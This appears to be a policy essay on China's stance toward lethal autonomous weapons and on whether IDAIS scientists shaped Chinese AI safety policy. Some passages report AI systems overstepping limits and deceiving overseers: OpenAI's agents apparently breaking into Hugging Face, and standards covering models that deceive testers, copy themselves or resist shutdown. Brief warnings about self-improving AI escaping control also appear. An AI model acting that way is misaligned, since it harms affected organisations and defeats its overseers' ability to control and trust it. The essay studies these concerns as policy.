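
In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed an open letter asking the parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons to protect the world from lethal autonomous weapons. Two of the signatories headed Chinese companies, James Chow of UBTECH Robotics and Robert Li of Sankobot. Both are entrepreneurs, so their signatures are weak evidence of what Chinese computer scientists think.

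### China's papers on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has activated it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot chooses its targets. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

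Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons and wanted states to agree on a definition first. It has held both positions since.

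China proposed its own definition in April 2018. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, quotes the five features that the Chinese paper attributes to a lethal autonomous weapon:

- Lethality: it carries enough of a charge to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once somebody has activated it, nobody can stop it.
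- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios, or targets".
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings without human help and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, called this description very narrow, with many exclusions. It also noted that the paper did not include support for a ban.

On 13 April, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it did want a new protocol to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation stressed that the ban should be "limited to use only". Countries could therefore still develop and manufacture the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition to test fully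 autonomous swarms of drones.

In December 2021, China submitted a broader position paper on military AI to the convention's Sixth Review Conference. The *People's Daily* presented it as China's first proposal on regulating military uses of AI, according to CCAS's *China Presents Its Position Paper on Application of AI in the Military*, a digest from an Indian research centre. China urged major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also wanted humans to keep control of weapons and be able to suspend them at any time.

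The 2021 principle is much stricter than the 2018 definition because it treats any weapon that nobody can switch off as unacceptable. Under the 2018 definition, such a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it is also lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate and capable of evolving.

China (2022) partly reconciled the two in a July 2022 working paper by dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons would have to be secure, reliable, manageable and in line with international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight. Unacceptable weapons have the same five features as in 2018. In the version filed with the convention's expert group, CCW GGE (2022), China condemned weapons with "all of the five characteristics".

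The same paper describes the features, in rough English, as including but not limited to the five. Officials could use this wording to argue that the list is open and that other dangerous weapons might be unacceptable too. However, if a weapon must have every feature on the list, each added feature makes the prohibited class smaller. China has not cleared up the ambiguity.

### A group of drones that escapes the ban

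Suppose an army officer sends 30 armed drones to search an area of ten kilometres by ten for six hours. Each drone looks for vehicles that resemble tanks or armoured carriers, chooses one and dives into it. Nobody approves the individual attacks. The officer can recall the drones by radio, and their software does not change during the mission.

| Feature in the 2018 definition | The drones | Present? |
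|---|---|---|
| Lethality | They carry explosives that destroy vehicles and kill the people inside | Yes |
| Autonomy | They search, choose and attack without approval, although an officer sets the area and can recall them | Arguable |
| Impossibility of termination | The officer can recall them | No |
| Indiscriminate effects | They attack only what they classify as armoured vehicles | No |
| Evolution | Their software stays the same | No |

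The drones have at most two of the five features, so China's proposed ban would not apply to them. They could still kill many civilians. Suppose the area contains 20 armoured vehicles and 200 lorries and buses. The software recognises 90% of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 2% of the lorries and buses for armoured vehicles. The drones then attack 18 armoured vehicles and four civilian ones, so nearly one attack in five is a mistake.

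International humanitarian law would still require the commander to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. But the ban would not require a soldier to approve each strike, and a soldier might have noticed that a target was a bus.

The drones could become more dangerous without falling under the ban. If the enemy jams the radio link, the officer can no longer recall them, but the manufacturer can still say they have a recall function. Even if the manufacturer removed that function, the drones would still choose among targets and their software would still not learn, so they would lack two of the five features.

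No sensible commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it would attack regardless of the target, which could include the commander's own troops, and nobody could switch it off.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Xi met Biden in Peru in November 2024, he publicly agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons, according to MIRI. The American and Chinese leaders had never agreed on such a limit for military AI before.

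The understanding concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps leading up to it. If an AI system analysing satellite and radar data warned of incoming missiles, a leader with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the understanding requires, but might have no way to check the warning in time. American policy has been broader on paper since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which keeps a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

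China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first reduces the danger that a Chinese leader will launch before an enemy attacks. But a false warning could still lead to a launch by making a leader believe that an attack has begun.

The understanding also provides no way to check whether either side keeps to it. Nuclear forces are among the most secret parts of any military, and the PLA does not publish detailed rules for its own. Human control over nuclear use is a recommendation in China's public texts, on the four-degree scale. It may be binding inside the PLA, but outsiders cannot tell.

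Two years later, Xi and President Trump reportedly extended the principle to other military decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The details come from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. He also described the agreement as a rule against launching any major military operation without a human involved.

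What the understanding requires depends largely on the word "major", which Bessent did not define. The 30 drones would probably comply because an officer sends them out, even though no human approves any of their attacks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

China's account is vaguer. Global Times reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said something similar about AI in general in Shanghai that July, and the newspaper does not quote him on military decisions. China may well have agreed to the terms Bessent described, but it had not published them by late November, so its diplomats could later maintain that Xi had accepted only the general principle.

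### Military AI in the arms-control white paper

China's general texts on AI mention armed forces briefly. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi's government asked all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI. Three months earlier, Ambassador Zhang Jun had gone further by asking the UN Security Council to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" (quoted in MIRI's memo). Taken literally, his request would rule out the 30 drones, which China's own definition does not cover.

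The arms-control white paper of November 2025, which warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, contains the fullest recent statement of official policy on military AI. According to Concordia AI, the central government called for:

- weapons that stay under human control;
- "safe, reliable and controllable military applications";
- quality control, and procedures for responding when something goes wrong;
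- global rules that states agree on by consensus;
- measures against the spread of dangerous military AI.

The government also repeated that it does not want an AI arms race.

Unlike the proposed ban, most of these requests would apply to the 30 drones. An army that followed them would test the drones' software, measure how often it mistakes buses for tanks and prepare for a lost radio link. But the white paper sets no maximum error rate and does not require a person to approve each attack. A general could send out the drones and claim that they were under human control because an officer had chosen the area.

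The white paper's nuclear section does not mention AI, which is surprising because Xi had reached his understanding with Biden only a year before. China's main public document on arms control thus does not repeat the most specific promise its leader had made about military AI. Concordia AI cautions that Chinese government bodies have raised the nuclear risks of AI elsewhere, so the omission probably does not mean that Beijing had dropped the subject.

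In a paper to the parties to the weapons convention the same year, China advocated putting people at the centre of military AI, complying with humanitarian law and trying to minimise collateral casualties (CCW, 2025). These principles are reasonable, but almost any army could claim to follow them.

### Summits and votes

Governments have also discussed military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. Each summit ended in a non-binding text, and China endorsed only the first. The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons in several sessions, often after a vote in its First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament.

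| Date and place | What states decided on | Result | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, The Hague (REAIM) | A call to action on responsible military AI | About 60 countries endorsed it | Endorsed |
| December 2023, UN General Assembly | Its first resolution on autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | Abstained |
| September 2024, Seoul (REAIM) | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 countries endorsed it | Did not endorse |
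| November 2025, UN First Committee | A resolution to complete the elements of a future instrument on autonomous weapons | 156 for | Abstained |
| February 2026, A Coruña (REAIM) | 20 principles on military AI | 35 of 85 countries signed | Did not sign |
| October 2026, UN First Committee | A call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | Abstained |

The figures for A Coruña come from Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. It summarizes the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul together, which could wrongly suggest that China stayed out of both.

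The A Coruña principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. They also encouraged countries to share information about how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security". China's white paper had called for human control and quality control ten weeks earlier, so Beijing probably had little objection to the principles themselves. Sharing information about oversight would have been harder for China, given how little the PLA publishes.

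China gave no detailed public reason for declining. It may also have preferred UN forums to a series that American allies had founded, though it endorsed the text at The Hague. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The United States did not sign at A Coruña either, so refusing did Beijing little harm.

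Explaining its abstention at the UN, China told the First Committee in October 2025 that it would support negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Lieber Institute essay by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University. China meant that states should first agree on what an autonomous weapon is and how much the rules should cover. It also prefers to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because the major military powers belong to it.

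Abstaining lets China avoid opposing most of the developing world, whose support it seeks on AI, without committing itself to negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five countries that voted against the 2026 resolution. In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

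### The Geneva conference of 2026

The convention's parties had a chance to move from discussion to negotiation in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September their expert group adopted its final report by consensus, so China, which is a party, did not block it. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the report contained elements for a future international instrument but did not fix the instrument's legal form.

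The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that proposed negotiations. The United States suggested taking five years to develop a non-binding instrument.

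Russia held up the conference on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. After an all-night final session, the parties agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. They did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

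China does not seem to have caused the failure of the Geneva talks. Activists blamed Russia most, but also the United States. Relaying *The Guardian*, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. The list is imprecise because it includes European and NATO states in general, while the same report names Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) gives the same account from the same source, so it is not independent confirmation.

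Openness to a protocol would not be a change of policy, because China had supported a binding protocol in principle since 2016. In March 2026, Mako predicted that Chinese delegates would keep repeating familiar positions. The outcome in Geneva suits those positions, since states will first work on the content and each party keeps its veto over the result.

### The case for a narrow ban

Beijing has some good arguments. A ban on every weapon that can select and attack targets without human approval would probably include the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Sailors have only seconds to react, and these guns mostly fire at objects with nobody on board. Few navies would give up these guns. States therefore need to agree on which weapons a ban would cover before they adopt one.

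A ban also does little if the strongest armies stay outside it. China can fairly say that it would be accepting limits that the United States and Russia vote against. A treaty banning only a short list of weapons that no army wants could at least bring everyone in, and the parties could strengthen it later. Chinese officials can add that their proposal would ban the worst weapons and regulate the rest to ensure an appropriate degree of human involvement.

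Many of Beijing's critics also want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Ship guns would be restricted. The 30 drones might be too, because they look for vehicles, unless their errors made them count as unpredictable. The ICRC's plan would ban a version that hunted individual soldiers, while China's would allow it if the drones could tell soldiers from civilians or somebody could recall them.

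### The critics' case

Critics reply that China's ban would forbid almost nothing. Mako mainly objects that it covers only weapons with all five features at once, which leaves out many autonomous weapons that China itself is developing. The drone example supports his objection. An army would have to design a weapon badly on purpose for the ban to apply, and humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add very little to existing law.

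In 2018 the Chinese delegation limited the ban to use, which weakens it further. A country could stockpile the forbidden weapons and decide in a crisis whether to respect the treaty. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, forbids states to transfer the weapons as well as use them.

Regulating "acceptable" weapons could in theory make up for the narrow ban, but Mako finds that China's wording leaves a lot of room for autonomy. The wording fits a system that a person supervises and can interrupt, as the officer does with the drones, better than one in which a person approves each target. He adds that responsibility is harder to assign when the human role is small. If the drones hit a bus, the officer may blame the software and the manufacturer may blame the officer's choice of area.

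Outsiders would also have trouble checking how China applies its own standards. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it reveals very little about its reviews. Mako says the same of other major powers, so the secrecy doesn't prove bad faith, but it means that a promise of "appropriate" human involvement depends on the PLA's own judgement.

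The critics are right about the scope of the ban. Beijing's arguments justify defining autonomous weapons and keeping some of them legal, but they don't justify banning only weapons that have all five features. China could prohibit weapons that nobody can stop, as its 2021 paper implies, and still keep its ship guns and supervised drones.

Nobody has yet written the rules for acceptable weapons, which will determine whether China's position as a whole has any substance. The expert group has until 2028 to draft them, and Chinese delegates will have to decide whether a human must approve each attack, supervise the weapon, or only deploy it.

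## Whether the scientists moved the policy

China's position on autonomous weapons is older than the IDAIS meetings, so the scientists cannot be its source. The dates are much closer on frontier AI. Between 2023 and 2026, both signatories and officials began to discuss loss of control and models that deceive their testers, and some signatories were well placed to persuade officials. It is hard to establish whether they did, because the Party does not publish its drafting papers and two groups watching the same technology may choose the same words independently.

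### What would count as influence

A good case for influence would combine three kinds of evidence:

- Order: the idea appears in the scientists' text before it appears in any official one.
- Distinctive wording: both texts share a phrase or figure that other writers would be unlikely to choose.
- A carrier: a known person or meeting could have taken the idea from the scientists to the officials.

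Distinctive wording matters most as evidence that the scientists influenced an official text. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking that influence is 50% likely. If "human control" would appear in 90% of texts with influence and 80% of texts without it, finding the phrase would raise the estimate only to 53%. If a demand for a third of research spending would appear in 30% of texts with influence and 1% of texts without it, finding the demand would raise the estimate to 97%, but not finding it would lower the estimate only to 41%.

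One Chinese document does pass all three tests. The signatories of the March 2024 Beijing statement wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later the founders of CnAISDA wrote, in the Chinese text that Singer and colleagues reproduce, that the international community should have the means to curb the "distribution and operation" (分发和运营) of dangerous models. Few people would choose this pair of words independently, and Yao and Xue Lan belong to both groups, so the scientists' statement almost certainly shaped CnAISDA's. But no official text is known to have taken the phrase from CnAISDA's statement.

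### Meetings and posts that could have carried ideas

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' announcement, does not name the officials who welcomed the scientists' statement at the Beijing meeting, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on AI policy. Two days after the meeting, Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted it. The timing suggests a link to the meeting, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* (2024) reports that he also visited Baidu that day and talked about AI's importance to future economic development. Other senior officials were touring AI laboratories around the same time because the annual legislative session had just taken place.

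Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley Park, gave a speech on AI governance on 24 March. He said that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but the dangers he listed included fake information and leaks of private data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* found no new official position in the speech, and Wu gave no sign that the Beijing meeting had changed officials' minds.

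Xue Lan has the best-documented access, as an outside adviser to the State Council. Such posts matter because academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies, while company executives have less say than their American counterparts (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). Outsiders do not know what advice Xue gave. In an interview with a state-run magazine in March 2024, he proposed international "bottom lines" against dangers such as loss of control. These would work like the global rules on civil aviation safety, and each country would handle the ordinary risks of AI use itself. Concordia AI thought Chinese diplomats might be open to this. Two and a half years after the interview, no known official text had proposed common rules of that kind, so Xue's access did not guarantee that officials would adopt his ideas.

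Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025, three months before he warned in public that self-improving AI could escape control. According to Concordia AI, he also said that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight. Nobody has published his briefing, and the official readout does not mention loss of control, so it is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before that warning, so he may have learned from the briefing how far he could go. He does not seem to have signed any IDAIS statement, so if he did persuade the Politburo, a Chinese scientist would have influenced policy, but the dialogues would not necessarily have done so.

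Gao Wen of Peking University, who led the Politburo's earlier session on AI in 2018, is also better known for a later warning. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that an artificial general intelligence might improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Neither man's public warning is good evidence of what he had told the leadership.

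Zhou Bowen's position puts him closer to the writing of official texts. He has chaired TC260's AI safety working group since March 2026, and six months later the committee published version 3.0 of its framework, with new material on models that deceive testers. Two of his researchers had signed the Shanghai statement on deception. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but it is not known who drafted those passages, and TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports. Versions 1.0 and 2.0, published before Zhou had the job, also warned about AI that copies itself and seeks power. The state may have appointed him because it had already decided to write more AI safety standards and needed someone who knew the subject.

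Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed IDAIS statements, met two senior officials in July 2025. Before the conference, he and Yao joined Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Craig Mundie of Microsoft in a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to official accounts, the foreign guests told Chen that progress must be balanced with safety, and Hinton told Long that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably also raised the frontier risks he was discussing in public that week. That is likely, but we can only guess whether Chen then raised them with Xi.

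Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, but wrote only that its experts "may be influencing" the leadership.

### Official language from before the dialogues

The best argument that the dialogues didn't move the policy is that officials used the central phrase first. Sheehan traces it to September 2021, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Global AI Governance Initiative repeated this almost word for word in October 2023, and Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai in 2026. The Oxford signatories, whose statement came out 13 days after the Initiative, wrote that "sufficient human control needs to be ensured", according to CHAI. If officials had been copying the scientists, "sufficient" would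 probably appear somewhere in the official texts, but those texts kept "always".

But the chair of the 2021 committee was Xue Lan, who signed three IDAIS statements between 2024 and 2025. Fu Ying, another signatory, led the drafting of 2019 AI principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. The early dates therefore show only that the dialogues did not introduce the idea of human control to China's government. Chinese experts may have introduced it through ordinary advisory work years before the dialogues began.

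The 2021 wording was also a real change. Chinese leaders had long said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and China's control over its own technology. The committee wrote instead about human control over AI. Xue may have persuaded the ministry to accept this idea, or his committee may have written down what the ministry already wanted.

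Ideas about dangerous AI were also circulating in China independently of IDAIS. Huang Tiejun, who later signed the Beijing statement, wrote the 2021 paper with Gao. According to Logogram, the paper lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of risk. TC260 warned in version 1.0 of its framework, in 2024, that AI might become self-aware, a danger that is not among the Beijing red lines. The drafters could have taken the idea from the 2021 paper or from elsewhere, including films.

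In 2022, a year before the Oxford meeting, the prominent Tsinghua University scientist Zhang Bo spoke about loss of control at a major internet conference in Wuzhen. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became nearly as intelligent as humans. Machine intelligence was still rudimentary, he said, but "unexpectedly, we have already lost control." He was speaking about unreliable neural networks, not superintelligence.

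### Reasons that do not involve the scientists

As Chinese models improved, the government had more reason to worry about them. Xiaomeng Lu argues in DigiChina's forum that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers considered the safety of foundation models a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Singer and colleagues add that a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory would trouble the leadership more than a foreign one, because China blocks most foreign services. This explanation fits the order of events in 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 in January and the Politburo held its session on AI in April. It does not account for the official wording of 2021 or 2023, when Chinese developers were further behind.

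Incidents best explain how quickly officials acted in 2026. According to Concordia AI, within about two months of the first official warning about the agent program OpenClaw, the national cybersecurity team had issued guidance for several kinds of user, the Ministry of State Security had published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and TC260 had drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing the software. The scientists had by then been asking for red lines for two years without any comparable response. Anthropic's Mythos model probably influenced both the London signatories and the minister of state security, who named it in his own warning.

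But the incidents came too late to explain everything. Xi warned of loss of control in January, at the Politburo's session on future technologies, before the OpenClaw warnings and Mythos. The attack on Hugging Face probably had little effect on his Shanghai speech of 17 July either. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in only the day before, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. TC260 published version 3.0 two months later, so it had time to take the attack into account.

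China's wish to lead global governance explains much of what it says abroad. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, which gave them a reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not they shared the concerns in it. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Lu argues that China cannot be a credible leader unless it engages with concerns that other countries share.

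On this account, officials would adopt the language of AI safety abroad faster than they changed regulation at home. Asia Society's contributors reported something like this from Shanghai in 2026. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In the same publication, Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said "safety" meant security and control of information. But foreign audiences cannot have been the only reason for Xi's remarks, since he had also stressed AI safety to a domestic audience a few days earlier.

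Official policy may also have influenced the scientists, who may have chosen warnings that officials would tolerate. Logogram writes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, but have considerable freedom when the leadership has not yet decided on a position. Some may also want to join a global class of farsighted thinkers. The London signatories concentrated on misuse, which Graylin expected Chinese regulators to accept more easily, and mentioned loss of control only in a closing warning. But Mythos is at least as good an explanation for the focus on misuse, and many of the signatories were foreigners with no need to please Beijing. If Xi had been following the London statement three months later, he would probably have said more about criminals and less about AI escaping control.

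### Human control and the one-third budget

Officials adopted human control but not the one-third budget, although both ideas had supporters with access to the government. Xue Lan, whose committee wrote the human-control norm, also co-wrote an October 2023 paper with Yao and foreign scientists proposing the one-third share for major technology companies.

Two signatories, Zhang HongJiang and Zhang Ya-Qin, made domestic proposals for safety spending that were below a third. In March 2024, the month of the Beijing statement, Zhang HongJiang told a Chinese roundtable that at least 10 or 15% of AI research spending should go to safety and security, noting that the nuclear equipment industry spends 95% of its research budget on safety. Huang Tiejun called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but he doubted that anyone would do it.

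The cost to companies cannot be the only obstacle, because the state could have tried the idea cheaply on its own grants. Four days after the Beijing meeting, China's main fund for basic science announced a programme on explainable and general AI, with 25 grants of 800,000 yuan and six of 3 million. A third of the 38 million yuan total would have been under 13 million, or less than two million dollars. The programme had a section on AI safety or security, but it was mostly about poisoned data and attacks on models. The fund must have planned the programme well before the meeting, but the one-third figure had been public since October.

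| Explanation | Human control | A third of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| The IDAIS meetings persuaded officials | Poor fit, because the official phrase is older | Poor fit, because officials have not taken up the figure |
| Chinese advisers persuaded officials | Good fit, through Xue's committee | Poor fit, because Xue supported this too |
| Chinese models neared the frontier | Fits the stronger warnings of 2025 and 2026, but not the original phrase | Partial fit, because companies still catching up want to spend on capabilities |
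| Incidents forced a response | Fits the technical detail of 2026 | Says little about budgets |
| China wants to lead global governance | Fits the speeches abroad, but not the 2021 norms | Good fit, because a quota would burden companies and win few allies |
| Scientists adapted to officials | Possible, because the phrase was already safe to use | Fits the lower figures at home, but not the signatures on a third |

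No single explanation fits both ideas well. The most plausible account combines two of them: Chinese experts supplied ideas and wording, and officials took up those that served aims they already had. A rule that keeps AI under human control suited the Party's wish for control and left officials free to decide later what it required. A spending quota would have imposed an exact requirement on companies and given the leadership little in return. Singer and colleagues similarly conclude that ideas about AI safety cross borders when they complement national interests.

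This account can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, since whatever officials adopt can be said to have suited them, so it needs a prediction that could fail. If it is right, officials should keep adopting the scientists' descriptions of danger but not the burdensome duties they propose, such as independent approval before training, until an incident or a foreign agreement changes officials' incentives. If officials adopted a binding duty of that kind without such an incident or agreement, that would be good evidence that the scientists had changed what officials wanted.

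### Records that would settle the question

Drafts of the 2021 norms, the Initiative and Xi's speech would be the best evidence, especially if they included notes on who proposed each change. The text of Zheng's briefing would show whether the Politburo heard about loss of control in April 2025. The Party is unlikely to release any of these soon.

Some of the evidence is easier to get. Chinese universities send policy memos to the leadership, and scholars' official biographies sometimes list the memos on which a leader wrote comments. A memo on loss of control from Xue's or Yao's institute, dated shortly before an official text changed, would be much better evidence of the scientists' influence than a meeting with unnamed officials.

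Researchers could also compare when different government bodies started writing about deception or self-copying. The signatories' advice would be a likely cause if ministries advised by IDAIS signatories started well before the others, but not if all of them started within weeks of the same incident.

Standards may offer the clearest test of the scientists' influence, because TC260 publishes drafts for comment and China's voluntary national standards usually list the organisations that wrote them. Researchers can check whether the coming standards for AI agents include clauses on deception or resisting shutdown, which draft first included them, and whether Zhou's laboratory or a signatory's institution helped write the standards.
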